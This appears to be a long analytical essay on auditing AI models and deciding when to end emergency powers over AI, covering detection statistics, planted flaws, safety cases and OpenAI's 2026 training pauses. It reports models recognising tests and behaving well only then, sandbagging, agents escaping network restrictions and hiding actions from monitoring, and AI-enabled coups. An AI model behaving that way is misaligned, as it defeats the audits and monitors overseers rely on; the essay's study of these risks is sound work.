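*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) is a good example of setting a test's rules in advance. The study used a large language model to audit much simpler models that predict what will happen to patients. The researchers recorded their plan and judging rules at 10:43 on 9 November 2026, before training any model, and sealed the list of planted flaws at 13:06 the same day, so nobody could later count a near miss as a success. In each of three separate runs, the AI auditor missed a reversed effect of one symptom on the predicted chance of death, but found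 a flaw of about the same size in another model. An ordinary audit script found both flaws.

### What 59 out of 59 would show

Suppose auditors examine 59 models with independent planted flaws, mixed with sound ones, and find every flaw. If their true detection rate were 95%, the chance of a perfect record would be

0.95^59 = 0.048, or 4.8%.

Auditors with a rate below 95% would achieve this record less than 5% of the time. This is what statisticians mean when they say, with 95% confidence, that the rate is at least 95%.

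Now the same auditors examine a model that people actually want to use, and find nothing. If there was a 50% chance beforehand that it had a dangerous flaw, and the auditors miss 5% of such flaws, the chance is now

(0.5 × 0.05) ÷ (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.048, or about 5%.

The two 4.8% figures match by coincidence. The calculation holds only if a sound model always passes. If the auditors wrongly flagged half of all sound models, the chance of a flaw after a clean result would be 9%.

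At the detection rates researchers have measured so far, a clean audit is much less reassuring.

| Audit | Detection rate | Chance of a flaw after a clean result, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| AuditBench, hardest group of models | 22.2% | 44% |
| AuditBench, ordinary conversation | 35.5% | 39% |
| AuditBench, best tool | 58% | 30% |
| 59 planted flaws out of 59 | At least 95% | About 5% or less |

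The AuditBench figures are only a rough guide, because its investigator knew that each model had a hidden behaviour and always had to guess. Anthropic's three out of three is too small a sample to establish a reliable detection rate either, since auditors with a detection rate of only 37% would catch all three saboteurs about 5% of the time. With a 37% detection rate, a clean audit leaves a 39% chance of a flaw.

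One miss would not have to rule out the certificate, because finding 92 flaws out of 93 would show the same 95% rate. To show a rate of 99%, auditors would have to find 299 out of 299. The organisers should choose the number of flaws beforehand, because auditors who could keep adding flaws until their record looked good enough would eventually pass by luck.

Independence is the hardest condition to meet. AuditBench has 56 models, close to the 59 needed, but each pairs one of 14 behaviours with one of four training methods. In the extreme case, auditors who found one version of a behaviour would find all four. Finding all 56 would then count as only 14 independent successes. That would show a detection rate of just 81%, and a clean audit would still leave a 16% chance of a flaw.

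Repeating an audit with the same method can miss the same problem each time, just as three smallpox searches would miss the same cases if they all avoided the same dangerous district. Using ordinary conversation, AuditBench's investigator identified a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but it identified a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17 of 64. On one group of models, it found a hidden bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 attempts. Other tools found that bias in up to 15 of 16, so changing the method helped far more than repeating it.

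### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

The rate at which auditors find planted flaws is useful only if they would find natural flaws about as often. Sheshadri and colleagues concede that their planted flaws may be easier to find, because they trained each behaviour into the model directly. Such narrow training changes a small, recognisable part of the model's internal activity, while a natural flaw might be more spread out.

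Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this concern in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They used seven training methods to give small language models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that the quirk appeared about equally often with every method. Then they tried to detect the quirk with tools that examine a model's internal activity.

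The results varied greatly between methods. The most realistic method, which mixed examples of the quirk into a normal stage of the model's training, often made the quirk harder to find. Quirks were generally much harder still to find in models that had learned them by imitating another model's answers. Szablewski and colleagues conclude that there is "substantial doubt" about using current planted models to judge such tools. The models were very small and the quirks trivial, so the exact results can't be assumed to hold for a dangerous model.

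Planting a flaw can also make a model harder to audit. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 published models that had been trained to follow a hidden rule, for example about whether to buy a car. The training had damaged the models, which scored 86% as well as the original in ordinary conversation and only 47% on a measure of how natural their reasoning looked. Some answered only yes or no even when asked for reasons, and auditors did worse as a result. When Wang and colleagues retrained the models more gently, one tool became better at revealing the rule in those that had recovered most.

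So the error could be in either direction, though overconfidence seems the greater danger for a model with a natural flaw and otherwise normal abilities. Wang and colleagues recommend checking that a model with a planted flaw shows that flaw, keeps its general abilities and still produces natural answers and internal activity. None of the 11 earlier studies they reviewed had checked all of this. A certificate should require these checks, require flaws planted by several methods, and report the detection rate for the method auditors found hardest. If auditors found 95% of planted flaws but only 60% of natural ones, a clean audit would leave a 29% chance of a flaw, rather than the 5% implied by the planted flaws.

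Auditors could also test themselves on flaws that arose without anyone planting them. They would examine an older model without knowing what users had later found wrong with it, and count how many of those flaws they caught. METR made an informal comparison of this kind when it noted some mild misbehaviour in Opus 4.6 that Anthropic's assessment had missed. The method would still overstate the share of flaws that auditors catch, because it leaves out any that nobody has found yet.

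### Models that recognise a test

An AI model, unlike smallpox, may detect that it is being audited and behave well for that reason. The UK institute's replay of its July incident did not rule this out for the newer Claude models.

Many models can recognise tests when someone asks them to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three leading companies did better than its predecessors.

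A model that can recognise a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested, or may not behave differently when it does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one recent study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much the same, and another which found that recognising a test and acting on it are separate abilities. These findings are somewhat reassuring about present models, but less so about a model with something to hide.

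A model's silence about a test is not good evidence that it hasn't noticed. Li and colleagues cite a finding that models which don't write out their reasoning mention being tested less than 1% of the time, though their behavior doesn't clearly suggest they are unaware of it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models and found a pattern in each that differed between test prompts and ordinary ones. Auditors could look for that pattern when a model doesn't mention being tested.

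Test recognition could greatly weaken a certificate. Suppose auditors find 95% of flaws in models that behave naturally, but half of all flawed models recognise the audit and behave perfectly throughout. The true detection rate is then 47.5%, and a clean audit lowers a 50% probability that a model is flawed only to 34%. Finding all of 59 planted flaws would not reveal this problem if the models containing them made no attempt to hide. Treutlein and colleagues used saboteurs with no training in hiding, and they list test recognition among the problems still to solve.

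At least some of the models with planted flaws should therefore behave well whenever they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers trained a model to do this, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in tests as it did with real users. If such a method worked on many hidden flaws, auditors could use it on a model they were unsure about. They would need access to the model's internals, and a model that had learned on its own to hide its flaws might not respond to the same adjustment.

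Auditors can also make tests harder to recognise, and measure how well models still recognise them. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models working as research assistants in a simulated AI company would sabotage safety research, and whether they could tell the simulation from real work. A certificate could require a recognition score near 0.5, so a score of 0.89 would make it fail even if the model had behaved perfectly.

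Withholding a certificate whenever a model recognises the test would sometimes block a safe model, but it is better than treating the test as informative. One outside evaluator has declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. A body that wanted to keep its mandate could abuse this rule by claiming that the model was pretending every time it got a good result. The body should therefore have to state what recognition score it would accept.

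A model might behave well only in tests. Records of real work avoid much of this problem because they will include the model's misbehaviour outside tests. When METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic was monitoring about 10% of its staff's use of Claude for coding, and METR recommended getting much closer to 100%. If each misdeed had an independent 10% chance of being in the monitored part, there would be about a 35% chance that ten misdeeds all went unmonitored. Full coverage would remove that risk, though the monitor could still fail to detect misbehaviour.

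### Models outside the body's control

A comparison group could show whether the body's safeguards are the reason nothing has gone wrong. An audit cannot show this, although it can suggest that a model is safe. The models that some developers release openly could serve as the comparison group, because anyone can copy them, run them on private computers and remove the built-in restrictions. If an open model were as capable as the ones under the body's control, and people used it just as widely for years without serious harm, that would be good evidence that the safeguards were unnecessary for models of that ability. If the open model caused harm that the controlled ones did not, defenders of the mandate would have much better evidence than a period without serious harm.

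Comparing open models with controlled ones has limits. If an open model causes no harm but is weaker than the controlled ones, that shows only that weaker models are safe. Open models may also have benefited from the controlled companies' safety training, as Italy benefited from other countries' Y2K repairs. A million copies of one open model don't provide a million independent observations of AI systems' goals, because they all share the same training. They come closer to doing so for misuse, because a million different people decide how to use them.

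A body with a monopoly on advanced AI would make this comparison impossible. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers a future in which the US government develops human-level AI in a single project under its direct control. She notes that the government might use the Defense Production Act, a law on supplies for national defence, to take up so much computing power that nobody else could train the most advanced models. Whether it could do so in practice is disputed, and she takes no position on whether centralisation would be wise.

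The project's monopoly would remove the evidence needed to end it, though this is an inference from the earlier cases and not one of her findings. Once no comparable model existed outside the project, nobody could observe what happened without its safeguards. The project could credit every quiet year to its own control, and critics would have no unprotected case for comparison.

The loss of evidence is a drawback of a monopoly, but having fewer advanced models in private hands could justify it if those models really were dangerous. A government that chose a monopoly should plan other comparisons from the start. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends separate teams for different approaches to safety, and those teams could train models in different ways and audit each other's. The project could also remove one safeguard at a time inside a sealed facility. That would be a weaker test than an open model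 provides, because the sealed facility is itself a safeguard and the model might detect it.

### Safety cases and what reviewers found missing

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers in other dangerous industries write them. A good safety case breaks a broad claim into smaller ones that reviewers can check separately, so it is well suited to serve as a certificate. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a centralised project to produce one at each formal checkpoint before the project is allowed to move to the next stage.

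In a published safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argued that a model secretly pursuing its own goals could cause severe harm only if it was as good as the best humans at acting unnoticed and understood its own situation well enough. Tests suggested that Gemini fell short and so could not cause severe harm in this way. The argument has the advantage of not depending on the model's goals.

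For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) spent about four person-months looking for weaknesses in the safety case. They praised DeepMind for setting out its argument unusually clearly, but found that it had not defined "severe harm". They had to supply their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion. DeepMind had also limited its claim to "internal deployment" without saying whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

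They also doubted that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after installing faulty code that sent millions of orders in 45 minutes. These accidents show that one bad change can get past ordinary checks, though not that a model could do such damage on purpose. A model that could pass off sabotage as a mistake might need to succeed only once to cause severe harm.

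Barrett and colleagues judged each piece of evidence by whether it would be more likely if the company's claim were true than if it were false. The tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini was bad at the particular tasks the company had set, but only weak support to the claim that it would lack the same abilities in real use. The company also had not ruled out sandbagging.

The case gave no date or condition on which it would lapse. Barrett and colleagues thought this a fundamental problem, because understanding its situation makes a model more useful and developers will keep trying to improve that understanding. They wanted the company to explain what observed behaviour would invalidate the case. They held the document to the standard for a real decision, although it was unclear whether Google DeepMind had used it to decide anything or had meant it only as research.

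METR found a similar gap in the Opus 4.6 report, which contained few falsifiable predictions about which long tasks the model could complete. To show that the model's abilities were limited, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, none of whom believed it could replace a junior researcher within three months. But five of them had first answered that it probably could or already did. They changed their answers after the company followed up, and METR worried they might have felt pressure to do so. Results from tasks that the model either completes or fails would have been harder to influence.

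METR had also wanted clearer, preferably falsifiable, statements of the capabilities a model would need to carry out sabotage. It dropped that objection and seven others after Anthropic revised the report. Outside review can therefore improve a safety case if reviewers see it early enough for the company to make changes.

Even METR relied partly on a quiet period, writing that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That was reasonable, and the reasoning behind the 59 planted flaws shows how much such a period can establish. If people had given the model 30 million independent tasks and would have noticed any serious attempt at harm, a clean record would show with 95% confidence that it made such attempts in fewer than one task in 10 million. The record would show very little about a model that would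 attempt harm only when given an opportunity those tasks did not offer.

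## Ending a mandate when a mistake could be irreversible

Even if auditors who had found all 59 planted flaws in a test gave an AI model a clean result, there could still be about a 5% chance that the model had a dangerous flaw. A body with emergency powers over AI could accept that figure and still refuse to close. It could argue that staying open by mistake would waste some money, while closing by mistake might leave nobody to correct the error.

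In this version of the argument, even a small chance that the threat persists justifies continuing the mandate, because the possible loss is so large. The argument does not depend on a quiet period.

### The decision rule

Let p be the chance that the body is holding down a real threat, d the yearly chance of disaster without the body if the threat is real, and s the share of those disasters that the body prevents. H is the harm from a disaster and C is the yearly cost of the mandate. The mandate is worth keeping for another year if

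p × d × s × H > C.

With p at 5%, d at 20% and s at 95%, the body lowers the yearly chance of disaster by 0.95 percentage points. It is then worth its cost if the harm from the disaster would be more than about 105 times the mandate's yearly cost. For a body that costs $1 billion a year, the threshold is a loss of $105 billion, about half of what Mueller and Stewart assumed for an attack on the scale of September 11, 2001.

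Almost any body passes this test if the disaster is human extinction. Even if p were only 0.01%, the $1 billion body would be worth keeping to avoid a loss of $53 trillion, roughly half of what the world produces in a year. A body facing an imaginary threat would also pass, as long as someone could describe a bad enough disaster and no one could show that p was zero.

However, the mandate might also cause a disaster of its own, for instance if the people who hold the powers use them to take permanent control of the state. If m is the yearly chance of that and K is the harm, the mandate is worth keeping if

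p × d × s × H > C + m × K.

When both disasters would be total and permanent, H and K are about equal and C is tiny by comparison. The decision then depends on whether m is smaller than 0.95%. The body can no longer strengthen its case by describing the threat as more terrible, unless the seizure of power would be less terrible than the threat. If m were 1.5%, ending the mandate would be better. But someone who thought a permanent dictatorship half as bad as the original disaster would count that 1.5% as 0.75% and keep the mandate.

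### Bostrom's case for strong prevention

The philosopher Nick Bostrom probably makes the best-known case for accepting extensive powers to prevent a catastrophe, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided this catastrophe because it has been lucky enough not to draw a black ball yet, not because its policies have been careful.

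Bostrom's main example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide, would use it whatever the punishment. To stop them, governments would have to watch everyone closely enough to intercept the first preparations. Bostrom imagines a tag worn around the neck, with cameras and microphones that AI monitors at all times. The system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

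He leaves open whether the urn contains a black ball, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it does not. His definition of devastation also includes disasters milder than extinction, starting at the death of 15% of the world's population or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. Survivors could rebuild after many disasters of that size, so H would be enormous but not unlimited, and a permanent dictatorship could be worse.

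Timing is his best argument against waiting for evidence. A surveillance system would take many years to build, but the warning could come only hours or days before the system was needed. A parliament that had dismantled its protection could therefore get clear proof of the danger too late to act on it.

Bostrom concedes that better means of social control could protect despots from rebellion. He also concedes that a world government would be a single point of failure, because a bad ideology or interest group that captured it might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Even a surveillance system kept on standby would, he says, create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism". He replies that a careful system built in calm times might forestall a worse one built in a panic, and that some added risk of tyranny might be worth accepting. But he does not judge the overall balance, so anyone who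 cites him in support of a permanent mandate still has to estimate m.

### The mandate as a route to a seizure of power

Research on AI and coups gives a reason to think m could be large. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's *AI-enabled coups* (2025) starts from the fact that people who seize power have always needed help from soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Sufficiently capable AI could replace those soldiers and officials. Leaders might build AI workforces loyal only to them, or somebody might plant a secret loyalty in systems that everyone else relies on. A small group might also have exclusive access to AI far stronger than anyone else's.

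If the leaders of an emergency body with sole control of the most capable models seized power, they might keep it much longer than past dictators have, because AI soldiers would not desert and AI surveillance could expose a rebellion early. A seizure of power might therefore belong in the same class as the disaster the body was meant to prevent. An agency that could only inspect models would be much less dangerous, so m depends heavily on which powers the body holds.

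The two risks are also linked. One reader of *AI-enabled coups* points out in a comment that people attempting such a coup would have to trust AI to seize power for them, and could not easily use other people to control it. Misaligned systems could then take power for themselves. If so, the more likely it is that models have dangerous aims, the more dangerous it is to let a small group depend on them. A high p is therefore a reason to guard against AI, but also to worry about the people given the power to do so.

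### Two probabilities that nobody has measured

On the Future of Life Institute Podcast, Tom Davidson estimated the coup risk over the next 5 and 30 years. Such figures are personal judgments, because there have been no AI-enabled coups to count. There have been no AI catastrophes either, so d is equally uncertain, and audits still detect too few flaws to measure p.

A decade in which the body has not abused its powers is weak evidence that it never will. If the yearly chance of a seizure of power were 0.95%, ten years would still pass without one about 91% of the time. For the same reason, a decade without a disaster under the mandate's protection is weak evidence that the threat has gone.

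Suppose reasonable estimates of p run from 1% to 20%, and those of d from 2% to 20%. The yearly chance of disaster that the body averts is then between 0.019% and 3.8%, a 200-fold range. If estimates of m run from 0.01% to 1%, the rule can support either decision. Whoever chooses the numbers therefore decides the result, and the body usually has the most staff available to choose them.

The rule is still useful for finding changes worth making whatever the true numbers are. If a power adds to m but prevents few disasters, parliament should remove it even if the rest of the mandate continues. The rule also makes disagreements more specific, because we can ask defenders of the mandate what value of m would change their minds and ask critics the same about p.

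### Preventing a disaster or only postponing it

Applying the rule one year at a time can also go badly wrong when the loss is permanent. With the same figures of 5%, 20% and 95%, and with m at 0.5%, the rule favours another year of the mandate, because 0.95% is more than 0.5%. If nothing changes, it will favour every later year too. Over 30 years, the chance of one catastrophe or the other would be about 15%. If parliament ended the mandate at the start, that chance would be about 5%, because there was only a 5% chance that the threat was real.

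The yearly rule counts a disaster as prevented when the body may only have postponed it. If the threat is real, it will still be there whenever the mandate ends. Postponement has some value, since people get to live through the years in between, but it does not save the long-term future. Another year of emergency powers helps save that future only if somebody uses the time to repair the weakness or find out whether it exists. If three more years were enough for a permanent repair, the total risk would be about 1.6%, much lower than the risk of ending the mandate immediately.

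In Bostrom's account, a period of vulnerability ends when people can afford to stop a dangerous technology from causing unacceptable damage, or when they lose the ability to use it. If neither happens, the vulnerability is permanent. A body that asks for more time should explain how it will bring one of those outcomes closer. If it has no such plan, it is in effect asking for permanent powers, and parliament should judge the request by its likely effects over decades.

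### Expiry unless the body shows new evidence

The simplest safeguard is a law that ends the mandate by default on a fixed date, unless the body holding it presents evidence gathered since the last renewal. Renewal can become a formality, as with the yearly notices that extend the American emergency of 2001. Someone who does not hold the powers should therefore decide on renewal, and the law should define what counts as evidence.

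Strict enforcement has the opposite danger, because a body that was holding down a threat might have nothing new to show and lose its mandate just before the disaster. If p is 5%, nobody can show that the threat probably exists, yet keeping the mandate might still be right. When the disaster would be irreversible, the law should let the body keep its powers without proof that the threat is likely, but only if it has run tests that could have lowered p and outside reviewers have checked that the mandate still passes the decision rule.

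A mandate could also lapse by accident because parliament was deadlocked or in recess. A single, non-renewable automatic extension of a few weeks would deal with that. A harder problem is that a body that needs new evidence of danger every year has an incentive to exaggerate, so the reviewers need access to the raw results and not just the body's summary.

### Returning powers in reversible steps

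Parliament could instead withdraw one emergency power at a time and restore it if trouble followed. OpenAI similarly lifted a pause on training in stages in the summer of 2026, after its models broke out of a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and evaluations were going ahead in August while the largest planned runs of one kind remained on hold.

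The powers that add most to the risk of a coup and least to protection should end first. The body that holds them will probably prefer the reverse order, giving up minor powers first and presenting this as progress.

Each step is a withdrawal test, but a very poor one if the only warning sign is the disaster itself. If a real threat would strike in 20% of unprotected years, it would take 14 quiet years before the chance of such a run happening by luck fell below 5%, and the disaster would probably strike during that wait. The test therefore needs smaller warning signs that occur more often. If a real threat would cause an average of two minor incidents a year, 18 months without any would be about as informative as 14 years without a disaster.

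Stepwise return fails if the threat gives no minor warnings. A capable AI system with dangerous aims might behave well until the last important restriction was gone. It also fails when a step can't be reversed. Parliament can restore a licensing rule within days, but once a developer has released a model openly, nobody can recall every copy. Irreversible steps should come last and require much stronger evidence.

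### A standing watch with a trigger for recall

After 1980, WHO kept a small program to watch for smallpox but did not continue the vaccination campaign. A similar program for AI would have a small staff and few powers, and the law would restore the emergency powers for a limited time if a specified trigger were met.

Hastings-Woodhouse's proposals for reporting danger inside a government AI project would suit such a watch. Technical staff would report at regular intervals, whenever the effective computing power used in training had grown by a set factor, and whenever a model showed an ability on a list drawn up in advance. The threshold for a report would be well below the threshold for a halt, to give leaders time to respond. For urgent cases she points to CRITIC, an American system for sending critical intelligence to top officials. In its first year, it cut the time for a message to reach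 the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

If the trigger is too sensitive, repeated recalls will recreate the permanent emergency, or people will learn to ignore the alarms. If it is too strict, or is based on the wrong signs, the powers will return too late. A fast warning also does little good if people need years to rebuild what they dismantled. To respond within Bostrom's hours or days, the watch would need equipment and trained staff in reserve, and somebody could misuse them.

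Bostrom suggests requiring several independent parties to give permission before such a system can operate. Choosing how many to require involves a trade-off. Suppose five people hold keys, and in a real emergency each has an independent 90% chance of being reachable and agreeing, while a would-be dictator has a 10% chance of winning over each.

| Keys needed | Chance of recall in a real emergency | Chance that a would-be dictator succeeds |
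|---|---|---|
| All five | 59% | 0.001% |
| Any three | 99% | 0.9% |
| Any one | 99.999% | 41% |

Three keys look like a good compromise here, but only because the five people decide independently. If one president had appointed them all, persuading the president might be enough to get three keys.

### OpenAI's halt in September 2026

OpenAI faced a small version of this problem in deciding when to lift a halt on its own work. The halt delayed its products, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to end it early, whereas an emergency body has an incentive to prolong its mandate.

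On 20 September 2026, an AI agent in a training run got past OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The agent was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web. OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The company stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and use of tools for its most capable models. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that this was the company's second halt in three months and that it expected to "hit pause" again.

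OpenAI set two conditions for restarting. It would confirm that it had closed the gap, and it would do more adversarial testing, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards. The first condition is good because the check could fail. The second, as worded, only requires the testing to happen, whatever it finds. During the halt, OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). It describes full safety cases as something OpenAI is still working towards.

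OpenAI resumed frontier AI training on 1 October, without access to the live internet. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that teams of AI agents had tried to break out of their restricted environments and had found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI said it had fixed. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out layers of protection, including isolated research environments, close monitoring of models that staff use, and safeguards against misuse and misalignment in models released outside the company.

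The flaws the agents found show that the tests could detect something, much as the chickenpox cases did for India's smallpox searchers. They don't show how many flaws remained. Two teams working separately could have estimated that. If each team found ten flaws and five were the same, each would have found half of the flaws the other found. That would suggest that each team found about half of all the flaws, so there were about 20, with five still undiscovered. The estimate would be too low if both teams used copies of the same model, because the copies would tend to miss the same flaws.

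Outsiders also had little chance to check the evidence before the restart. OpenAI disclosed it on 23 October, three weeks afterwards. A day earlier, METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, had reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a separate review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to Reuters, OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes. On 16 November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other organisations would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company, though these assessments could have been more useful before 1 October.

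Restarting training was probably still reasonable if OpenAI's account of its tests is accurate. The agent had reached only a public chatbot, OpenAI had closed the known gap, and it could stop training again if another appeared. OpenAI would need much stronger evidence, checked by outsiders beforehand, for a step it could not reverse, such as releasing one of those models for anyone to copy.
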